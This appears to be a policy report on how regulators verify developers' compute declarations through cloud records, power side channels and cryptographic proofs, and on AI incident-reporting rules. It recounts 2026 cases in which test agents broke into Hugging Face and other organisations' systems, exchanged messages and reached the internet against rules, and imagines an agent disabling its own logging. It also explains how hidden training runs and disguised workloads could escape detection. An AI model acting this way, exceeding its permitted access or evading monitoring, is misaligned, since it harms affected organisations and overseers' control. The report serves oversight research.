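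President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. That did not by itself remove the grounds for the customer-identification proposal, which also rested on an order about malicious cyber activity that Trump had issued in 2021. But a proposed rule is not binding until the department makes it final, and neither proposal by itself entitles a regulator to any cloud records.

Even in full operation, the American scheme would not have let officials check A's account. Cloud providers were to report on foreign customers, while American developers reported on themselves. Because A is American, officials would have received A's declaration and, separately, the location and capacity of B's cluster, but B would have had no duty to say that A was the customer.

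### A compute balance

Now suppose that a regulator does have both. It can set the computation that A declares against the computation that B's chips could have performed, much as an auditor compares a shop's takings with its stock. The upper limit is

*maximum computation = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds*

For A's 100,000 chips over 90 days, the theoretical peak is 100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 7,776,000 seconds, or about 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No real job reaches this peak, because chips wait for data and for each other, and they break down. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the chips achieve. At 40% utilisation, A's chips performed about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

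A says that A-5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, with 2.6 × 10²⁶ on cloud B and the remaining 0.4 × 10²⁶ in its own data centre. The compute calculated for B's chips is 0.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP more than A declares for them. This gap depends entirely on the 40% figure, though it looks serious because it is five times the amount at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

| Utilisation | Computation performed | Left over after A's declared 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
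|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | Less than nothing: A declared more than the chips did |
| 33% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | Nothing |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 46% | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

If the chips averaged 33% utilisation, A's account is exactly right, but if they averaged 46%, A could have trained an undisclosed second model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Because the difference is about 13 percentage points, the balance can detect a hidden run of that size only if B knows the utilisation to within about 6 points either way. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, would shift utilisation by only 1.3 points.

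A bill is not precise enough to confirm a developer's account. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, which multiplies the rented capacity by an assumed utilisation, from an empirical one, which uses readings from the machines. Only the empirical estimate can help confirm the account, because utilisation is the number in dispute and the theoretical estimate relies on an assumed value for it.

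The peak rate needs checking as well. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. With a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the same inputs give 1.6 × 10²⁶, so their estimate implies a lower peak rate. Peak rates also vary with the format in which a chip stores numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak of Nvidia's older A100 as 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format and 624 trillion with 8-bit whole numbers. A provider that reports chip hours should therefore report the chip model too, and the developer should declare which formats it used.

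The balance is best at detecting large understatements. If A had declared 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the American states' threshold, that figure would imply that its chips had averaged less than 12% of their peak for three months. Even without precise readings, a regulator could ask why a company had paid for 100,000 chips and left them mostly idle.

### What belongs in the declaration

A gap between A's report and B's readings can also have an innocent explanation. Developers run experiments, restart failed jobs and abandon disappointing versions. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a system takes two to four times as much computation in total as the training run itself. On that estimate, developing A-5 would take between 6 × 10²⁶ and 12 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over many months and perhaps several data centres. B's readings would include any of this work that ran on B's machines, whether or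 not A was legally required to count it.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count everything they spend on a project, including discarded branches and any "teacher" model whose outputs they use to train the final one. They criticise guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for letting developers leave out repeated calculations and abandoned versions. Their example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. They say this figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model DeepSeek had used to improve V3.

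They would let developers leave out the computation behind models and data that others had released openly, and any work done purely to reduce risks to society, such as testing whether a model could help with weapons. The second exemption keeps developers from being penalised for safety work under a threshold, but it would leave a gap in a compute balance, because safety tests use chip capacity just as other work does. A regulator would need two totals from A, one for deciding whether a legal threshold applies and one for comparison with cloud B's records.

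Casper and colleagues also want the accounts itemised and open to audit, which would help close the gap. A might list 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the main run, 0.3 × 10²⁶ for versions it abandoned and 0.2 × 10²⁶ for experiments. These total 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount the chips performed at 40% utilisation. B could then check whether jobs of roughly those sizes ran on the dates that A gives, but it could not tell whether an "experiment" was a model that A meant to keep.

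### Hardware and cryptographic checks

The balance would be stronger if regulators could measure utilisation without relying on anyone's software. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but none is ready to verify a frontier training run.

Chips already count their own activity, but whoever controls the machine can alter the figures before anyone else reads them. Rahman and Tajdari's approach would need hardware that protects the readings from tampering, signs them so that nobody can substitute others, and confirms that the monitoring software is genuine. Kimpson and colleagues stated in November 2026 that the protected connections and trusted monitoring software did not yet exist. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, also assumes that current GPUs offer little trustworthy telemetry, and explores whether the timing of calculations and memory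 access could be used instead.

Another option is to measure workloads from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models it had not been trained on. They then disguised training in four ways. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without having been trained on them, and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule designed for the fourth disguise raised its detection rate to at least 98%.

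The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%. With the same slowdown on A's cluster, a 90-day run would take 125 to 293 days, which might deter a company racing its competitors. But a regulator would need physical access to the machines and probably a permanent presence on site. Nobody knows how well the method carries over from one chip to 100,000.

Recognising training is also easier than measuring how much of it took place. A power meter records the total energy, which Kimpson and colleagues break down as

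*energy = declared operations × energy for each + hidden operations × energy for each + overheads*

The regulator knows the total energy used and the number of declared operations, but not how much energy each operation took, because that varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Suppose that a declared operation can take 1 to 1.3 units of energy, that a hidden one takes 1, and that overheads are fixed. If each of A's declared operations took only 1 unit, the regulator would still have to accept a total of up to 1.3 units per declared operation. The difference could power hidden work equal to 30% of the declared work. For A, that is 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10% of the cluster's capacity.

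Their measurements on A100 chips gave worse results than this made-up case. With power readings alone, they could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because capacity refers to the declared number format, and hidden work might use a faster one.) This worst case assumes that every unknown favours the cheat, but a schedule they devised could still hide at least 41%. When they gave the regulator more information, including the ability to rerun the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell as low as 5.9%.

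On A's cluster, 5.9% of capacity would be about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A meter that accurate would detect a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP but not one at the EU's threshold. Even this comparison is optimistic, because A's chips are not A100s and Kimpson and colleagues assumed a perfect meter.

They also assumed that the declared work took place, which a meter cannot confirm. Cryptographic methods are meant to confirm it. A proof of training is mathematical evidence that a company carried out the run it describes, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Kimpson and colleagues point out that proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, and that a "hollow" model can, with little computation, pass existing zero-knowledge proofs about running a model. Even a sound proof that A trained A-5 as declared would not rule out that A also trained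 something else on the same chips.

Some of the hardware for such checks is already on sale. Nvidia's H100 and some processors from AMD and Intel include a trusted execution environment, a protected area that lets others verify which code is running inside it without revealing the code. Heim and colleagues hoped that developers could use it to prove, for instance, that they had run a particular safety test, but found in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such uses in commercial operation.

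### Where the cloud's records run out

Checks on cloud B's machines cannot detect training that a developer runs on another provider's machines. A developer that wanted to stay below a reporting threshold could divide its training among several providers, as money launderers divide large deposits to avoid bank reports. Heim and colleagues thought this impractical if the threshold sat just above the largest existing models, because the next generation would need about ten times as much computation and therefore more than ten providers. This argument is weaker for a model only moderately over the threshold. A-5's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be split among four providers to stay under a threshold of 10²⁶, although moving a training run between four companies would still be slow and awkward.

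Providers could compare records to detect a customer who splits a job among them, but they are competitors, and Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict what they share. They suggest official guidance, or techniques that let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. A regulator that received each customer's total from every provider could add them up. Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer who does a quarter of a job on each of four clouds still needs an unusually large cluster on each one.

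When a developer uses its own data centre, no cloud provider has billing records that could confirm the developer's account. The regulator therefore has only A's report of the 0.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that A performed in-house, and a company such as Google, which builds data centres for its own AI products, can perform far more than that in its own facilities. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections for these cases. They would also apply extra scrutiny where the cloud provider and the developer are close partners, since both gain from rapid progress and might agree on a false report. Amazon and Google have such ties to Anthropic through their investments in it.

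Providers abroad may be subject to different laws. An American cloud company that reports on a European customer may break European privacy rules, and the EU's top court has twice struck down agreements for transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues propose that providers report instead to the government of the customer's own country, which would then share some of the information. This works only if that government is willing to take part. A developer could also move its training to a country with no reporting requirement.

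Cloud providers' records can also miss frontier models adapted from published weights. If an operator downloads a frontier model and adapts it with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a rented cluster, the provider's record shows a job one-fiftieth the size of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, and the chip hours don't show what model the customer started from.

Customers' privacy limits what a provider may look at, even on its own machines. Heim and colleagues report that providers will not open customers' data without permission unless they must do so to keep the cluster working or to comply with the law. They consider direct inspection of code and data unacceptable and would often have providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. These limits protect customers, but reporting only on suspicion suits an investigation better than a combined view, which needs routine totals for companies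 that are not under suspicion. Totals for each large customer would be a reasonable compromise, because they show how much computing power a company used without revealing what it wrote or built.

### When the cloud also sells the model

Most of this concerns customers who rent chips. When cloud B sells access to a finished model such as A-5 through a marketplace, it is more useful to know who is using the model and for what than how much computation A used. Heim and colleagues exclude these services from their definition of a compute provider, though they say the same roles could extend to them.

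B's bills identify operator D, the payroll company, and show how much it bought, but not whether B keeps D's prompts, whether B's staff may read them, or whether A receives copies. The answers depend on the terms for the particular service, which may differ between Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and between models on the same marketplace. A regulator would have to ask each provider what it stores, for how long, who can open it and what it passes to the developer. Without those answers, officials investigating a leak like the one at D might request logs from a company that never had them.

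Sales figures are easier to get, but harder to verify than they seem. B might report that A-5 handles 30 billion tokens a day on its marketplace, and A might report the same number. If A took its number from the statement that B sends with each payment, both reports rest on B's count, and their agreement doesn't confirm it. But B could underpay A by undercounting, so A has a reason to measure the traffic itself. The most useful thing for a regulator to request may be whatever A uses to check B's payments.

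## How do regulators learn of incidents, and how many do they miss?

Routine filings and cloud records describe models in ordinary use. Regulators learn of incidents mainly when a company decides that an event fits a legal definition and reports it. They also hear from affected outsiders, users and journalists. Both sources miss events, and regulators can roughly estimate how many from the overlap between them.

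### Triggers and deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

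Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, whichever model they run on. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so regulators will receive few of these reports before then. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for developers that have signed it and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents they report.

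California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

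Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. New York's original law covered incidents tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended law uses California's definition.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Companies responsible for high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities |
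| EU, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU, Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | As Article 73, with 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | As Article 55 |
| California | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority |
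| New York, from January 2027 | Developers that the law covers | Same definition as California | 72 hours | DIGIT |

One failure can trigger two EU reporting rules. If a recruitment tool built on A-5 illegally rejected older applicants, its maker would report to a national authority, and developer A might have to report to the AI Office once it learned of the failure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody is required to combine the two sets of reports or publish them.

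The deadlines also allow more delay than they appear to, because they generally run from the day the company learns of an event. In the payroll leak at operator D, the data was stolen on 3 March, but A learned of it on 9 March. If the leak counted as a serious incident, A's 15 days under the Code would end on 24 March, three weeks after the theft. A developer with weaker monitoring would learn of the leak later and could report it later without missing its deadline.

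Under the Code, after first reporting an incident, signatories update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve it, then send a final report within 60 days. Officials therefore have to link several documents from one company before they compare them with other companies' reports.

### A leak that only Brussels hears about

Suppose some of the 400 employees in the payroll leak live in the EU. Data protection is a fundamental right there, so A arguably has to report the leak to the AI Office. A has nothing to report in California or New York, because the leak caused no death or injury and was far from catastrophic, and because the agent was obeying a fraudster's email, not deceiving A. Article 73 probably doesn't apply either, since software that updates payroll records is unlikely to count as high-risk. Under the EU's general data protection law, the employers would normally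 have 72 hours to report the leak to a data protection authority, which is separate from the AI Office.

The position reverses if an agent in A's own offices disables the logging that A uses to watch it, and an engineer notices before any damage is done. Under the EU's definition, this is not a serious incident unless it is also a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. California and New York would require a report if the agent's deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But A makes that judgement first, so officials may never learn of the case if A decides the increase was not material.

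A regulator in Brussels and one in Sacramento could therefore each hold a complete file of legally reportable events with no event in common.

### The federal demand for reports

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, but the Trump administration began demanding reports in October 2026. Its Super Intelligence Force acted after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted visa applications through a State Department website. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's official term for AI.) *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

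The force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They also described reporting as a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The article adds that the reported demand did not specify how anyone would monitor compliance or what penalty a company would face for failing to report.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, was assigned to build a reporting system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

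It is not yet settled whether reporting will become a legal duty. Stan notes that the force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter proposes examining a legal requirement to notify the government. On 17 October, Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the force was considering such a requirement, MeriTalk reports. Michael sounded more worried about Congress. In The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, he warns that without a framework the public trusts, legislators could write a regulation that would "kill the industry". He also promises to publish the laws that already apply to AI companies. One Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

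On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary safety accord. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The article gives no deadline for incident reporting.

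### Control incidents and near misses

The most precise federal definitions come from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a voluntary document that NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the NSA (National Security Agency) issued on 16 October. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA singled out unreleased agents that run with reduced safeguards. Reports under these practices could therefore reveal some of the internal use that product-based rules miss.

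The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system itself causes a control incident, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which somebody attacks a computer system. A near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

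"Uninstructed" excludes anything the agent does on an attacker's orders. The payroll leak is not a control incident, because the agent followed instructions hidden in an email. It could have been one if the agent had sent out the same bank details on its own initiative. This distinction makes sense for studying whether agents stay within their mandates, but it is awkward for a combined view, because the 400 employees' data leaks either way and D may not know at first whether an attacker instructed the agent.

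The agencies ask companies to meet their legal reporting duties first, then to share control incidents and near misses voluntarily with NIST's AI centre and a counterpart at the NSA. The National Law Review adds that these voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Companies should also notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach another target. A notified company can then give the regulator a second account of the event.

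The document gives outsiders little other help. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga objects that the document isn't intended for firms harmed by an agent. His company sells security services to such firms, but his objection is consistent with the document's stated purpose. He also recommends that companies keep their own access logs out of an agent's reach and treat the agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence.

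Near misses can expose a weak safeguard before anyone is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries build near-miss reporting into their monitoring, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. It is hard to decide what counts as a near miss. A regulator would not want a report every time a filter blocks an agent, which might happen 10,000 times a day, but it would want to hear about an attempt that was stopped only because a firewall happened to be misconfigured.

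MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering adding a section on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions to its main incident-response guide, and will examine what AI incident reports need to contain. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May wanted common reporting formats and contracts that spell out when a supplier must notify its customers. Such contracts might have shortened the six days A took to discover the payroll leak.

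### Reports that do not depend on the developer

Regulators can also learn of incidents from the people and organisations affected. In the United States, CISA has been working on a rule that would require large parts of industry to report cyberattacks against them. Congress wanted the final version by autumn 2025, but CISA was still taking comments in February 2026, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Under this rule, a firm could report a break-in by an AI agent without knowing that AI was involved, and officials could not then connect the report to any model.

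Individuals complain to the company whose product they use, go to the police or talk to a journalist. California's law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. But few people will have seen one, because much of the definition depends on what happens inside the developer.

Three public databases collect cases that reach the press or that volunteers submit:

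| Database | How it finds cases | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions | Alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Reputable news media | Incidents that have caused harm; hazards, or potential dangers |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public submissions | Sudden events that become public and cause, or could cause, harm |

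These databases include unproven allegations and harms too small or too diffuse to meet California's definition. An event that happens entirely inside a company can appear in them only if someone discloses it.

Mengesha and colleagues warn that the news-based databases capture only a fraction of all AI harm. Because of their sources, they favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread ones. The number of entries is also a poor guide to how often AI causes harm, because it combines several quantities:

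*recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share recorded*

Suppose agents built on A-5 carry out a million tasks a month, one task in 10,000 goes wrong, and 5% of the failures reach a database. The database gains 5 entries a month. A year later, the agents carry out two million tasks a month and fail at the same rate, but journalists have become more interested, so 10% of the failures reach the database. It now gains 20 entries a month, although A-5 is no more dangerous per task than before.

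Mengesha and colleagues estimate the trend in use separately from the trend in harm. If harm grows faster than use, each use has become riskier. This method works without knowing what share of incidents is recorded, as long as that share stays fairly stable. They don't classify the trend when the evidence is too weak. The method also requires usage figures, which companies seldom publish or file.

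Even the harms in a database are difficult to count, because a single entry can represent one person or tens of thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, which represented two cases, and twelve for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Of those twelve, six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composites that presumably account for nearly all of the total. One of the composites was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so the database's largest numbers may have come from a developer, even though the database looks independent of developers.

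### Evidence that reports go missing

Yan and colleagues (2025), whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, so automated monitors leave many incidents for people to report. The study could only count incidents that a monitor or a person had reported, so it does not show how many went unnoticed. Estimating that number would require knowing how many of the incidents found by monitors people would also have found on their own, which the study does not show either.

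Medicine has better evidence, because researchers can search patients' records for drug reactions and check how many of them doctors reported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median study found that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some settings, but in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share unreported was still 85%.

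Those rates won't carry over directly to AI. Many of the doctors were reporting voluntarily and first had to suspect the drug, whereas a few large AI developers keep detailed logs and are legally required to report. But the review covered long-established systems with agreed forms and a known recipient, and they still missed most of the cases they were set up to collect. An AI regulator has no reason to assume that a new system will capture nearly all incidents from the start.

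For AI agents, the closest comparison is the Mitiga executive's tally. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and puts the real number of cases at more than 80. The higher figure comes from company reports and documented instances, so it omits undocumented cases. One account may also cover several actions, and he may have divided actions into cases differently from the companies. The gap between the two figures is a reason to look further, but it does not measure the rate of under-reporting.

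### Estimating what both lists missed

A regulator with two separate lists of incidents can estimate how many incidents are on neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If 40% of the fish in a second catch are marked, the first catch probably took about 40% of the fish in the lake.

Suppose that in one year developers report 40 events, and outsiders such as affected firms and journalists report 25. After comparing the files, officials find 10 events on both lists. Developers therefore reported 10 of the 25 events that outsiders knew about, or 40%. If they report the same share of all events, their 40 reports represent 40% of the total:

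*N = 40 × 25 / 10 = 100*

The officials have seen 55 different events (40 + 25 − 10), so an estimated 45 more reached neither list. These figures fit the earlier formula for the number of reports, since 100 events minus 45 missed plus 10 surplus reports is 65.

With so few matches, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to 96, with a 95% range of about 60 to 130. That range assumes that the method's other conditions hold.

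They probably don't, because the method assumes that being on one list makes an event no more likely to be on the other. A dramatic break-in will reach the regulator from the developer and from the press, while a minor data leak may reach it from neither. Suppose that 8 of the 10 shared events were so prominent that both lists were bound to include them. They reveal nothing about how well either list covers ordinary events, so officials should set them aside. That leaves 32 developer reports, 17 outside reports and 2 matches:

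*32 × 17 / 2 = 272 ordinary events, plus 8 prominent ones = 280*

Officials have still seen the same 55 events, but the estimated total has nearly tripled to 280. A calculation based on two matches is too unreliable to publish as a finding, but it does show that the simple estimate is too low when prominent events tend to appear in both lists. The estimate is also too low when journalists learn of events from the developer's own announcements, because the second list is then partly a copy of the first. A regulator can reduce the effect of this copying by recording where each outside report originated.

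Overlooked matches raise the estimate. If officials recognise only 5 of the 10 shared events, they calculate 40 × 25 / 5 = 200, twice the original figure. They also believe they have seen 60 different events instead of 55. This mistake is easy to make because reports of the same event can differ. The payroll leak reached the regulator with three dates and three names for the same model, and a newspaper might have mentioned only "an AI payroll assistant". Loose matching lowers the estimate. If officials found all 10 real matches but wrongly matched 10 more pairs of reports, they would count 20 matches and estimate only 50 events, fewer than the 55 actually reported.

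Both lists must also cover the same kind of event over the same period. If developers report only what California's definition covers while outsiders report anything that hurt someone, few events will appear on both lists and the estimate will be too high. The regulator should first remove events from either list that don't fit a single shared definition.

The regulator has to count events inside a developer's offices separately, because outsiders have almost no chance of seeing them. If 15 of the 40 developer reports concern internal use, only the other 25 belong in the calculation. The estimate becomes 25 × 25 / 10, or about 63 events that outsiders could have seen. The regulator cannot estimate how many internal events went unreported, because it has no second list to compare with the 15 reports.

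A third list would help count the events that outsiders can see. With separate reports from developers, cloud providers and affected firms, statisticians can check whether some pairs of lists overlap more than others and adjust for the difference. They still can't account for an event that had no chance of reaching any of the three lists, such as a failure on a privately owned machine that its owner never noticed.

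An estimated total of 100 events implies that developers report 40% of them, while doctors in the median drug study reported 6%. At 6%, 40 reports would imply about 670 events. Legal duties and detailed logs might explain part of the difference, but a regulator who got 40% from its first year of reports would have good reason to suspect that both lists contained the same prominent cases.

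## What did the incidents of 2026 reveal about separate reporting?

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' computer systems without permission or sent them information nobody had asked for. Each company investigated its own cases and announced them separately, so the dates are scattered across company posts, police statements and news reports. Together, these dates give a rough test of whether a combined register of every company's reports would have revealed the events sooner.

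A disclosure can come late because the developer did not detect the event, or because it detected the event but was slow to notify anyone. Sometimes several parties each notice part of a problem and nobody connects what they know. A register is designed to fix this last failure. It can speed up notification only if companies have to report to it, and it cannot show an event that nobody has noticed.

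The table gives the main dates. "Unclear" marks a date that the published accounts described below leave open.

| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Affected party told | Government told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI's notice to the EU unclear | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
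| Anthropic: first three test incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July | Unclear | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth test incident | January | August | Unclear | Unclear | September |
| Meta: test incident | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August |
| Google: three companies hacked in a test | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | About 19 September |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September | September | Unclear |
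| Anthropic: visa forms | May and August | Unclear | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Police on 7 October; White House by 10 October | 9 October |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on Thursday 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which model had carried it out.

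The agents belonged to OpenAI and had been taking a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* [Willison, 2026] dates this contact to 16 July.) Neither company realised that they were discussing OpenAI's own agents.

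Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, and staff began stopping the test within six hours. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own break-in, which was part of the same incident OpenAI was investigating. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that appeared in OpenAI's investigation.

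Of the four cases, this is the clearest failure to connect what different companies knew. By 16 July Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and OpenAI had known since 5 July that agents had compromised one of its research servers. If one register had held both companies' information, including the server's name, an official might have matched it on 16 July instead of 20 July. A match four days earlier would not have helped Hugging Face much, because the attack ended on 13 July, but it might have helped OpenAI, whose agents gained further unauthorised access to its own systems on 19 July.

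An earlier response would have had to start inside OpenAI. In late May, according to its report, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the discovery of 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline, made some fixes and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The company concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner, and says the significance of the messages was not apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response.

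OpenAI's tools had detected something, but its staff had not recognised how serious it was. A regulator that received near-miss reports might have asked on 6 July why the tests were about to restart. It might equally have filed the report without acting on it, since nobody outside OpenAI was yet known to have suffered harm. The outside reviewers, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, had little chance to settle the matter because OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), a period that excludes all three warnings.

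The two companies' published accounts differed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* found that they described materially different routes for the attack, and that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. The dates differ too. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, as OpenAI says, Hugging Face detected it on Saturday 11 July, which is hard to reconcile with "earlier this week" in a post written on a Thursday.

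The incident affected more than Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update to its original announcement that the agents had used accounts on four other services, and that it would keep notifying the services' owners directly. A register would have had to record this as one event with several victims, who learned of it on different days. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, later sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

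### Four developers and one contractor

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began a review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. The earliest dated from April. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it had used, and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

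Irregular's other clients then disclosed incidents too. On 4 August, OpenAI reported an incident in one of the contractor's tests. EDRM (2026), a legal technology organisation, warns readers not to confuse it with the Hugging Face attack. Meta disclosed its case a day later, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Willison (2026) notes that Irregular had run that test as well. Irregular was therefore involved in cases disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, although OpenAI itself had run the test behind the Hugging Face attack.

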